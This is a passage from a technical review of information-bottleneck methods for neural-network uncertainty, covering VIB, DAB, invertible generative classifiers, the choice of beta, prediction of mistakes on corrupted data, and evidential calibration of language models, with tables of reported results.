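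In the crockery classifier, two shapes and four glazes make eight equally common kinds of object. If the encoder records only shape and uses two codes, the code information is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it also records glaze and uses eight codes, the code information is 2.08 nats. The extra detail raises the penalty by 1.39β at α = 1 but by 0.14β at α = 10. A large codebook with a high α can therefore preserve much of the within-class variety that VIB discourages, if that variety forms groups that the codes can cover.

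DAB's score, like any score computed from the features, cannot undo feature collapse. DAB can help only by representing familiar features more accurately or by weakening the pressure during training that erases differences between inputs.

### DAB's results

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained DAB on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the distance from the codebook separated CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers, which look quite different, and from CIFAR-100 photographs, which look similar. The table gives the AUROCs.

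| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DAB | 0.986 | 0.922 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| DAB with one code | 0.906 | 0.746 |

DAB wrongly ranked 1.4% of the pairs with a house number, less than half the ensemble's 3.0%. On CIFAR-100, DAB's rate was 7.8% and the ensemble's was 8.4%. That is close to a tie, but DAB uses only one network, which is a considerable saving.

Small differences between papers limit what we can conclude from these margins. The ensemble's AUROCs differ by 0.007 and 0.005 from those Mukhoti and colleagues reported for an ensemble of five, and DAB leads their figures for DDU by only 0.007 and 0.009. DAB's lead over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 is similarly small, at 0.006, but its lead on house numbers is larger.

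The most direct evidence for the codebook comes from reducing it to a single Gaussian, which lowered the AUROC by 0.080 on house numbers and by 0.176 on CIFAR-100. The theory would predict the larger loss on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more similar to the training images, because an input that falls in a gap between familiar groups can still lie near the centre of one broad Gaussian. With one code, DAB also scored lower than plain softmax entropy did in the experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, which suggests that compressing around a poor reference distribution can be worse than not compressing at all.

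Adding components is not enough by itself. The baseline that Apostolopoulou and colleagues call plain VIB used a mixture of ten Gaussians trained by gradient descent, and it scored lower than DAB did with a single code. How the reference distributions are fitted to the data therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many there are. Gradient descent fits the mixture and the encoder together, while DAB moves each code directly to the centroid of its inputs.

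DAB was worse than the ensemble at predicting misclassification on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.930 compared to 0.951. This conflicts with the general claim in Apostolopoulou and colleagues' abstract that DAB beats earlier methods, including ensembles, at both OOD detection and predicting misclassification.

The ImageNet experiments added DAB to large image networks with the backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) either frozen or fine-tuned. Freezing the backbone makes DAB much easier to add to an existing classifier, but DAB then cannot recover any detail that the backbone has already discarded. Fine-tuning lets the penalty reshape the backbone's features, which may improve or worsen them.

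To predict mistakes on ImageNet, Apostolopoulou and colleagues added a margin loss to the training objective and used a different β from the one in the OOD tests. The two sets of results therefore come from differently trained networks and do not show that one DAB network can do both tasks well at this scale. The results on predicting mistakes also cannot be credited to the codebook alone.

DAB also has more hyperparameters than VIB. The user has to set k and α as well as β, and the right k depends on how many groups the training features form, which may be unknown in advance.

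### A bottleneck in a network that cannot collapse

An earlier method also compares features with several Gaussians, but its network keeps nearly all the information in the image. In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) trained an invertible network, in which every feature vector corresponds to exactly one input.

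The classifier is generative, meaning that it estimates the density of an image under each class and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class. An ordinary classifier estimates these probabilities directly. If an image has a similar density under two classes, the generative classifier is uncertain between them. If the density is low under every class, the image is probably unfamiliar.

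Each class y has a Gaussian N(μ_y, I) in feature space, with a learned mean, and the reference distribution is their mixture:

q(z) = Σ_y p(y) N(z; μ_y, I)

This fixes the number of components at one per class, whereas DAB's codes do not belong to classes.

A bottleneck makes no sense for an exactly invertible network, because I(X;Z) is infinite. Ardizzone and colleagues solve this by adding a little Gaussian noise ε to the pixels, with a standard deviation σ of 0.001, so that z = g(x + ε). The network g cannot remove the noise, but it can amplify it relative to the image, which makes the original harder to recover. For small σ, their upper bound on I(X;Z) becomes a constant plus

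L_X = E[−log q(g(x + ε)) − log |det J|]

Here J is the matrix of the network's derivatives, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches or shrinks volumes around the image. L_X is the negative log-likelihood of the noisy image, the usual loss for a normalising flow. The constant includes −d log σ, where d is the number of pixel values. This term is about 21,000 nats for a CIFAR-10 image, and leaving it out does not affect the gradients.

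The label term is the log probability of the correct class under the mixture:

L_Y = E[log (p(y) N(z; μ_y, I) / q(z))]

The full loss is L_X − β L_Y. As in Tishby and colleagues' original version, β weights the label information, so a larger β puts less emphasis on the penalty. This is the opposite of its effect in VIB and DAB.

At β = 1, q(z) cancels and the loss becomes the ordinary likelihood of the image given its class, apart from a constant. This trains a poor classifier, with an error of 61.8% on CIFAR-10. The likelihood pulls each image towards its own class's Gaussian but does not push it away from the others, so the class centres tend to merge. The label also has very little influence on the loss, because describing a CIFAR-10 image takes about five bits for each of its 3,072 pixel values, or roughly 15,000 bits, while a ten-class label carries at most 3.32 bits. Ardizzone and colleagues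 therefore report γ = β/d, so that γ = 1 means β = 3,072.

A typicality test detects unfamiliar images by flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. It addresses the problem described earlier, in which a density model assigns higher density to a plainer dataset than to its own training data.

The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. The four OOD tests used CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, CIFAR-10 images with faint noise, coloured line drawings of the same ten kinds of object, and ImageNet photographs reduced to the same size. The last column averages the AUROC over these tests. The ordinary classifiers have no built-in density for the typicality test.

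| Training | Classification error | ECE | Maximum calibration error | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible, L_X only (γ = 0) | – | – | – | 0.745 |
| Invertible, γ = 1 | 10.27% | 0.54% | 3.25% | 0.688 |
| Invertible, L_Y only (γ → ∞) | 8.72% | 0.81% | 13.94% | 0.613 |
| Invertible, class likelihood | 61.75% | 4.17% | 30.58% | 0.739 |
| VIB, γ = 1 | 6.83% | 0.81% | 26.56% | – |
| Ordinary residual network | 6.51% | 0.76% | 29.29% | – |

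The combined loss at γ = 1 gives the best calibration in the table. These ECE values include all ten class probabilities, most of which are close to zero. They are therefore much lower than the usual ECE, which uses only the top prediction, and are not comparable with the values quoted earlier. The maximum error differs more between methods, though it can depend on a bin with few predictions.

VIB did not improve calibration over the ordinary network here, but its penalty was probably very weak. If the conversion from γ is a simple reciprocal, γ = 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.0003 in VIB's usual notation. Ardizzone and colleagues found that VIB did not converge for γ below 0.05, which would be a β above about 0.007. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about strong compression.

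The results on CIFAR-100 were more mixed. At γ = 0.1, the invertible network had a slightly lower ECE than the ordinary residual network (0.58% against 0.65%) but a much higher classification error (42.6% against 29.3%). The uncertainty of its predictions also rose slightly less on unfamiliar images than the ordinary network's did.

The OOD results do not support the idea that keeping all the information is enough for OOD detection. For the network trained on CIFAR-10 at γ = 1, the AUROC was 0.788 for rotated colours and 0.772 for faint noise, but only 0.546 for the ImageNet photographs. Even with no label term, the ImageNet AUROC was only 0.558. The network must give those photographs different features from the CIFAR-10 images, yet their densities look ordinary because the two collections have very similar colours and textures. DAB, whose features come from a network that focuses on the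 label, had an AUROC of 0.922 on CIFAR-100. This number cannot be compared directly with the ImageNet ones because the photographs are different, but CIFAR-100 also consists of small photographs of new kinds of object.

### The same method on ImageNet

In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) scaled the invertible method to ImageNet. Their network resembles ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, but has about twice its parameters and computation. They rescaled β to a convenient range, trained versions with values from 1 to 32, and tested detection on images with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog.

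| Training | Accuracy | Overconfidence | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible, β = 1 | 67.3% | 3.87 | 0.679 |
| Invertible, β = 2 | 71.7% | 4.13 | 0.736 |
| Invertible, β = 8 | 74.6% | 4.73 | 0.659 |
| Invertible, β = 32 | 76.2% | 4.94 | 0.558 |
| Invertible, L_Y only | 76.3% | 5.12 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 6.75 | – |

The overconfidence figure compares the error rate of very confident predictions with the rate their confidence implies. Among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, at most 0.3% should be wrong. A value of 3.87 means that about 1.2% were wrong, and ResNet-50's 6.75 means about 2.0%. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that the layout of the features contributes to the better calibration. Similar classes have overlapping Gaussians, so the network cannot be certain about every image of either class. For a tabby cat and a tiger cat, the distance between the two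 centres implies an average uncertainty of 20%.

More weight on L_X generally made corrupted images easier to detect on average, but detection varied widely between corruptions. At β = 2, the AUROC was 0.985 for impulse noise, which replaces random pixels, and 0.952 for altered contrast, but only 0.441 for changes in brightness and 0.309 for snow. The test thus usually ranked snowy images as more familiar than clean ones, even though it flags unusually high densities as well as low ones.

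The success of L_X is weak evidence for compression in the sense used by VIB and DAB, even though L_X is formally a bottleneck penalty. Ardizzone and colleagues note that their network retains orders of magnitude more information than classifiers trained with VIB. In practice, L_X mainly makes the features fit a known distribution, so that their density is meaningful. DAB is designed to achieve a similar fit while retaining far less information. Both methods explicitly model where familiar features lie, using more than one centre.

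### Evidence from outside the DAB paper

The published evidence for DAB comes mainly from the paper that introduced it, and recent work on single-pass methods tends to use older ones. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey discusses DUQ, DDU and two other deterministic methods, but not DAB. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, names only DUQ and DDU as methods that estimate uncertainty from features. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which proposes a way to add uncertainty estimates to trained models, uses DUQ and SNGP as its single-pass baselines.

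These choices leave DAB's narrow lead over DDU without an independent comparison to confirm it, though they are not evidence about DAB's quality. DAB also shares the limit that Gillis and Trappenberg find in other single-pass methods. It misses disagreement between distinct solutions because all its codes depend on one encoder.

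## What the penalty costs in accuracy

If the encoder discards too much information about the input, the decoder cannot identify the class. To tell ten equally common classes apart without error, the features must carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information about the label, and so at least that much about the input.

Below this level, some errors are unavoidable. Fano's inequality gives the minimum error rate P for K equally common classes:

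h(P) + P log₂(K − 1) ≥ log₂ K − I(Z;Y)

Here h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. With ten classes, the error rate is at least 3.4% if the features carry 3 bits of information about the label, and at least 19% if they carry 2 bits.

Above 3.32 bits, compression need not reduce accuracy. The crockery classifier can still distinguish cups from plates without information about the glaze. Compression can also improve accuracy on new images if it removes details that the network would otherwise memorise.

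### The first sweeps of β

In 2016, Alemi and colleagues compared VIB with other regularisers on the MNIST handwritten digits. One of these was label smoothing, which trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class.

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% |
| Dropout | 1.34% |
| Penalty on confident predictions | 1.36% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% |
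| VIB, β = 10⁻³ | 1.13% |

VIB misclassifies 25 fewer of the 10,000 test digits than the unregularised network. An earlier paper reached an error rate of 1.17% with the confidence penalty and slightly different settings, only four more errors than VIB. Alemi and colleagues claim only that VIB works reasonably well by itself, not that it is the best regulariser.

Alemi and colleagues also varied β. When it was very small, the network overfitted, with a higher error on test digits than on training digits. The best results came with β between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², where the average rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The error rose sharply once β passed about 10⁻². They explain that the features then carried less than 3.32 bits, which is too little to represent ten classes.

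Averaging the decoder's predictions over 12 feature samples, instead of one, reduced the error at intermediate values of β. The benefit disappeared at roughly the value of β where the error was lowest. Alemi and colleagues suggest that this could help choose β from the training data alone, but they did not study the idea extensively.

The version with two features made more errors and had a larger gap between training and test results, but it followed the same pattern. It still classified well at β = 0.1, where digits of the same class already overlapped heavily in feature space. The network with 256 features began to fail at β = 0.01, so a β that works for one network can be too large for another.

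For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues took an existing network with 80.4% accuracy, kept its features fixed, and trained new layers on top. Accuracy was 80.12% with β = 0.01, 78.87% with β = 0, and 78.75% with noise-free layers and no penalty. The penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the new layers, but did not raise it above the original network's. Alemi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to insufficient training or poor settings. Because the features were fixed, the experiment does not show how the penalty affects accuracy when the whole network is trained with it.

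### Why accurate networks have such high rates

Identifying one of a thousand equally common classes requires only 9.97 bits, yet the best ImageNet model had a rate of about 45 bits. The best digit models also had rates well above the 3.32 bits needed for ten classes. One reason is that the rate includes the mismatch between p(z) and r(z) as well as the information about the input. A ten-class network with a rate below 3.32 bits must therefore have lost label information, but the features of a network with a rate of 45 bits may carry fewer than 45 bits.

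A result by Kudo and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. They replace the decoder's log loss with a quadratic approximation and solve for the best encoder, using N(0, I) as r(z). For K equally common classes, this encoder has K − 1 features, gives all training images of a class the same means, and sets the variance of the noise to β. Substituting this solution into the closed-form rate gives

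rate = ½ (K − 1) log(1/β)

For ten classes, the rate is 45 bits at β = 10⁻³ and 30 bits at β = 10⁻². But the features carry at most 3.32 bits about the image, because they don't distinguish images of the same class. The rest of the rate comes from the mismatch between ten tight clusters and one broad Gaussian. A digit network with a rate between 10 and 100 bits might therefore keep little information beyond the label.

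Real networks probably keep some extra detail as well, because a small β puts little pressure on them to remove it.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, estimated the information in a digit-classification network without a reference distribution. With no penalty, the network's two features carried about 8 nats (11.5 bits) about the input. As soon as β was above zero, this fell to about 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), and the network still predicted the training labels almost perfectly. Fitting the training data did not require the extra information, although it could still matter for new images.

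### When the input determines the label

Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that changing β may not trace out a trade-off at all. The trade-off curve gives the most label information that features can carry for each amount of information r about the input. If every input has exactly one correct label, the curve is

F(r) = min(r, H(Y))

It rises in a straight line until the features carry all the label information and is flat from there on. The bottleneck objective then has an upper limit:

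I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

Features that copy the label reach this limit for every β between 0 and 1. A sweep over those values therefore gives the same corner of the curve each time, as in the earlier example of cat and dog pictures. Every point on the rising line is equally good at β = 1, as is every point on the flat part at β = 0. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates this theorem.

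The problem affects most image classifiers because each picture, even an ambiguous one, usually appears only once in the training set, with one label. If the input almost determines the labels, the best solutions for different values of β still lie close to the corner.

The repair that Kolchinsky and colleagues propose is to square the penalty:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)²

On the rising part of the curve, both information terms equal r, so the objective is r − βr², which is largest at r = 1/(2β). The features that maximise the objective therefore carry 1 nat of information at β = 0.5 and 2 nats at β = 0.25. For ten balanced classes, any positive β below about 0.22 puts the maximum at the corner.

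In the digit experiment, the squared penalty produced ten clusters of features at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. With three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own and the other eight digits shared the third, so accuracy could not be much above 30%. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. The squared penalty can therefore produce intermediate levels of compression, but only by merging classes in ways that need not be meaningful.

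Neither version can select a point on the flat part of the curve. If the label requires 3.32 bits, for example, no positive β will make an ideal encoder keep 5. The extra bits matter for uncertainty because they are the within-class detail that might reveal an unfamiliar input.

VIB networks change as β varies, partly because they minimise the rate instead of the exact information. In the solution by Kudo and colleagues, raising β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² strengthens the noise and lowers the rate by 15 bits, yet the features still identify the class almost perfectly. Varying β can therefore change the decoder's confidence without changing which details the features keep.

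### Why accuracy falls so early

With exact information terms and unambiguous labels, discarding the label does not improve the objective until β reaches 1. Noisy labels lower this threshold, but usually not by much. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, analyse a two-class problem in which a share p of the labels is flipped at random. The threshold there is (1 − 2p)², which is 0.64 if 10% of labels are wrong. About 45% of labels would have to be wrong for the threshold to fall to 0.01, the β at which the digit network began to fail.

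The noise that VIB adds does not explain the digit network's failure either, which suggests that training did not find a good solution. In the approximate solution by Kudo and colleagues, if the encoder placed every image in the right class, predictions from a single feature sample would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time even at β = 0.3. A plausible cause is that features carry little label information early in training, so the penalty pulls them towards N(0, I) before the decoder has learned to use them. Kolchinsky and colleagues also attribute their digit network's loss of all label information at a β of about 0.45, instead of 1, to practical details of the optimisation.

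An experiment by Tavakoli and Bose supports this explanation. They first trained an image classifier without any penalty and froze it. For each of eight values of β, they then trained a small encoder and decoder on its ten class probabilities. They compared these with VIB networks trained from scratch at each β, using MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

Averaged over the datasets and values of β, accuracy was 65.6% for the two-stage method and 57.3% for VIB. These averages are low because they include very strong compression. Most of the difference also arose there, because the VIB networks collapsed while the two-stage networks kept more of their accuracy. Tavakoli and Bose prove that compressing the output of a frozen network causes no additional loss at any β, provided that the output retains all the label information in the input. Much of VIB's accuracy loss under strong compression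 therefore seems avoidable.

In the same sweep, VIB also had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) and a higher cross-entropy than the two-stage method when β was at or below 0.036, so the lower accuracy from training everything together did not come with better probabilities.

The two-stage method is less promising for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because its encoder receives only ten probabilities per image, which makes feature collapse likely.

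### The cost at moderate compression

A moderate β usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Apostolopoulou and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using the same type of residual network for each.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% |
| Ordinary network | 96.2% |
| VIB | 95.9% |
| DAB | 95.9% |
| DDU | 95.9% |
| SNGP | 95.9% |
| DUQ | 94.9% |

On 10,000 test images, VIB and DAB are each about 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. DDU and SNGP lose the same amount without an information penalty, so compression reduces accuracy no more here than these other ways of adding a single-pass uncertainty score. The ensemble is 0.4 points more accurate than the ordinary network. On ImageNet, DAB with a frozen backbone came within 0.2 points of the original network's accuracy.

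The results of Kudo and colleagues support the same conclusion. VIB lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 92.1% to 93.3% on house numbers. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% over five datasets, compared with 92.1% for ordinary training. However, Kudo and colleagues report VIB's best accuracy over fifteen values of β, which favours it slightly.

For the calibration results, any β that gave more than 50% validation accuracy was eligible, so the well-calibrated networks may have been less accurate than the ones in this comparison.

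### Choosing β without unfamiliar data

Someone training a classifier often does not know what kinds of unfamiliar input it will meet. Tuning β on one kind may not help with another, as the Mahalanobis method's results on corrupted images showed. They then have only the training data and a validation set of familiar images for choosing β.

The most common choice is the β with the best validation accuracy. *EIB-Net* (2026), which uses VIB in a detector of AI-generated images, tested values of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The middle value gave 97.17% accuracy, and the other two gave 96.75% and 96.86%. Accuracy varied by less than half a point over a hundredfold range of β, so it is a poor guide to other properties that may vary much more.

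DAB's score does vary more over the same range. Apostolopoulou and colleagues measured its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from two unfamiliar datasets:

| β | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.925 | 0.700 |
| 0.0005 | 0.980 | 0.917 |
| 0.001 | 0.986 | 0.922 |
| 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.921 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.914 |

According to the paper, when β is very small, training does not keep the features close enough to the codes for distance to be informative, and when β is large, the features of training images lie so close to the codes that new images of familiar kinds can seem far away. The paper does not report the accuracy at each β, so readers cannot tell from the sweep whether accuracy would have revealed the poor result at β = 0.0001.

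The comparison between VIB and DAB shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs. The two had the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, but VIB's AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.715, against 0.986 for DAB. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so it does not measure where unfamiliar inputs land in feature space.

A network can also get worse at detecting shifted images during training without losing accuracy. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) follows a large image network, without an information bottleneck, as it is fine-tuned on ImageNet. The AUROC for detecting images from ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, peaked partway through and then fell by 0.059 with ordinary training, while accuracy on unshifted images was stable or still improving.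 Stopping at the best validation accuracy would therefore have missed the best detector.

Validation data can also be used to choose the β with the best log loss, ECE or AUROC for predicting mistakes. If the rate falls below the label entropy, the representation has lost label information and that β can be ruled out. None of these checks measures how the network treats unfamiliar inputs, and the best β can differ between tasks. For ImageNet with a frozen backbone, Apostolopoulou and colleagues used a β of 0.0025 for OOD detection and 0.02 for predicting mistakes.

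DAB's sweep suggests that the exact value of β may not matter much within a reasonable range. The AUROC varied by less than 0.01 on either dataset for β between 0.0005 and 0.01, a twentyfold difference.

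## Whether the scores predict mistakes as well as unfamiliar inputs

A score can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still predict mistakes poorly, because a network can get an unfamiliar input right, like the slightly rotated digit, and a familiar one wrong, like the smudged digit. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 ordinary images correctly and 60 of 100 blurred ones. A score that ranks every blurred image above every ordinary one, but orders the images randomly within each group, has an AUROC of 1 for detecting blur. Blurred images make up 80% of the mistakes (40 of 50) but also 40% of the correct predictions (60 of 150), so the score's AUROC for predicting mistakes is only 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.70. To do better, the score has to separate the blurred images the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.

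The earlier results for bottleneck methods fit this pattern. VIB's rate was worse than its entropy at predicting mistakes on FashionMNIST, and DAB beat an ensemble at detecting OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 but not at predicting mistakes.

### Mistakes on corrupted images

In 2022, Postels and colleagues tested whether single-pass methods can predict mistakes on shifted data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on the original test images and on versions with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Corruption doesn't change an image's correct label, so the network can still be right or wrong about it, whereas every prediction is wrong for a kind of object the network wasn't trained to recognise.

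They call the ability to predict mistakes "calibration", but most of the methods don't produce probabilities that can be compared with accuracy. So they measured how well each score ranks wrong predictions above right ones, using the AUROC and a measure based on the lift curve.

To draw a lift curve, one sorts the predictions from most to least certain and computes the accuracy F(q) of the most certain share q. Dividing by the accuracy F_R(q) of a random ordering gives the lift. The area under the lift curve (AULC), with S equally spaced values of q, is

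AULC = (1/S) Σ_i F(q_i)/F_R(q_i) − 1

A random ordering has an AULC of 0 on average. The relative area, rAULC, is the AULC divided by the AULC of a perfect ordering, so it is 1 for a perfect ordering and negative for one that is worse than random.

Suppose that five predictions, from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The accuracies of the top one, two, three, four and five predictions are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.6. Their average is 0.803, and dividing by the overall accuracy of 0.6 and subtracting 1 gives an AULC of 0.339. A perfect ordering would put both mistakes last and have an AULC of 0.45, so the rAULC is 0.339 / 0.45 = 0.75. The AUROC is 0.83, because five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right prediction are in the correct order.

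The table compares how well the methods predict mistakes and detect house numbers as unfamiliar. MIR reconstructs the input, and DCU uses contrastive training.

| Method | Mistakes, CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | Mistakes, CIFAR-10 (rAULC) | Mistakes, CIFAR-100 (AUROC) | House numbers, CIFAR-10 network (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.885 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.937 |
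| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.992 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.916 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | – |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | – |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | 0.843 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.663 |

DCU and Monte Carlo dropout show the difference between the two tasks most clearly. DCU detected house numbers almost perfectly, but it predicted mistakes only slightly better than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Dropout predicted mistakes much better than DCU, although it was much worse at detecting house numbers. The comparison is not exact, because the networks make different mistakes. DCU's network was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 94.5% compared with 88.5% for dropout.

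SNGP predicted mistakes better than any other single-pass method. On CIFAR-10 it achieved about 60% of dropout's improvement over softmax entropy. It took 0.44 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.17 for dropout with ten runs and 0.36 for an ordinary network.

DDU's weak result at predicting mistakes deserves less weight because it may partly reflect an unsuccessful reproduction. DDU's AUROC on house numbers was only 0.663 here, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues reported 0.979. The test also used only DDU's density score, without the softmax entropy that DDU pairs with it for ambiguous inputs.

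### Mistakes in driving scenes

Postels and colleagues also tested networks that label each pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or building. In one test, they added the same kinds of corruption to photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. In the other, they trained the networks on midday scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on scenes with a setting sun and increasingly heavy rain. The table shows how well each score predicted which pixels the networks mislabelled.

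| Method | Cityscapes (AUROC) | Cityscapes (rAULC) | CARLA (AUROC) | CARLA (rAULC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

The density scores of MIR and DDU were clearly worse than softmax entropy in both tests, and DDU's was worse than chance on the simulated CARLA scenes. On CARLA, SNGP also scored marginally lower than softmax entropy on both measures, although Postels and colleagues write that it consistently does better. Softmax entropy had the highest rAULC on CARLA but still failed badly in individual scenes. In one example with the sun below the horizon, all the networks labelled the sky as a building, and the softmax network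 was the most confident in this mistake.

Postels and colleagues think density scores are weak because an input's position in feature space is related to whether the prediction is correct but also reflects other properties of the input. SNGP instead computes its uncertainty from its class predictions. Postels and colleagues add that methods with fixed weights ignore uncertainty about the weights, which ensembles and dropout partly capture.

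They did not test VIB. If their explanation is right, VIB's rate should have the same weakness as the density scores, because it does not use the decoder's prediction. VIB's entropy does use that prediction, which may be why the entropy did better on FashionMNIST.

### Whether stronger regularisation helps

If protection against feature collapse improved the prediction of mistakes, stronger regularisation should raise rAULC. Postels and colleagues checked this with networks trained on MNIST and tested on digits rotated by up to 180°. The rank correlation between the regularisation setting and rAULC was 0.96 for MIR, 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ.

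The signs of the correlations for SNGP and DDU are ambiguous, because a smaller parameter means stronger regularisation in both methods and the paper does not make clear whether the correlations use the parameter or the strength. Either way, the two methods have opposite signs even though both use spectral normalisation, so stronger regularisation has no consistent benefit. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty was associated with worse prediction of mistakes, and the penalty weight with the lowest validation loss was zero.

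The relationship was clearly positive only for MIR. Rotation may favour MIR, because networks make more mistakes as digits rotate further, so a score that detects rotation also predicts mistakes. On the corrupted photographs, where mistakes may be less closely related to the change, MIR was only about as good as softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100.

### Evidential learning in language models

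Recent work on language models combines an information bottleneck with evidential deep learning, another single-pass method. A language model answering a multiple-choice question acts as a classifier whose classes are the option letters. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) often makes these models overconfident, and running a large model several times per question takes a lot of computation.

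An evidential network predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities, called a Dirichlet distribution, instead of a single set of probabilities. It turns the logit of each class j into a non-negative amount of evidence e_j, usually with the softplus function. With C classes,

α_j = e_j + 1, S = Σ_j α_j, p_j = α_j / S, u = C / S

Here p_j is the predicted probability of class j, and u is the uncertainty mass, also called vacuity. The table gives three examples with four answer options.

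| Evidence | S | Probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.2 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 20 | 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 25% each | 1 |

Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, so it is the same whether all the evidence supports one answer or two answers split it equally. The network is much more likely to be wrong in the second case. The highest predicted probability is lower in that case, so it may be a better guide to mistakes.

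A common training loss is the expected squared error, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

L = Σ_j [(y_j − p_j)² + p_j(1 − p_j)/(S + 1)]

When the other classes have no evidence, more evidence for the correct class always lowers this loss, so training can keep increasing it. The usual remedy is a KL penalty on the evidence for wrong classes. As *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) points out, this penalty does not directly limit evidence for the correct class, so the network can still become overconfident.

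According to *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023), evidential networks often classify less accurately than softmax networks because the functions that keep evidence non-negative create regions of zero evidence, where the network learns nothing from training examples.

### Adding a bottleneck to the evidence

Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, limit the evidence with a VIB penalty. Their method, IB-EDL, compresses the "pre-evidence", which consists of the logits for the answer options before the softplus. The language model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of these logits, and the reference distribution is N(0, I). The loss is

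J = E_z[L(z)] + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

where L(z) is the squared-error loss for a sample z of the logits. The rate has the same closed form as in VIB, so the penalty on the means is half the sum of their squares.

A small β is enough to stop the evidence from growing. Suppose there are four options and the wrong ones have no evidence. If the evidence for the right option rises from 20 to 100, L falls from 0.030 to 0.002. But at β = 10⁻⁵ the penalty on that option's mean rises from 0.002 to 0.050, so their sum goes up. Li and colleagues chose β separately for each model and dataset, with values between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ in the main calibration tests.

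IB-EDL uses a fixed formula, rather than a learned decoder, to turn the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage, arguing that a learned decoder might invalidate the lower bound on the label information. However, the original derivation shows that if the encoder sees only the input, an imperfect decoder can only loosen the bound.

Compressing the output also differs from compressing a large set of internal features. The uncertainty score depends on only a few numbers per question, so most details that might identify an unfamiliar question are already lost. The penalty mainly prevents extreme logits, much as a higher temperature softens probabilities.

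Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on six multiple-choice datasets, mostly about science and common sense. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the six datasets.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Ordinary | 80.7 | 16.2 |
| Llama2-7B | Evidential | 80.2 | 11.4 |
| Llama2-7B | IB-EDL | 80.9 | 4.8 |
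| Llama3-8B | Ordinary | 87.3 | 11.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Evidential | 86.8 | 7.6 |
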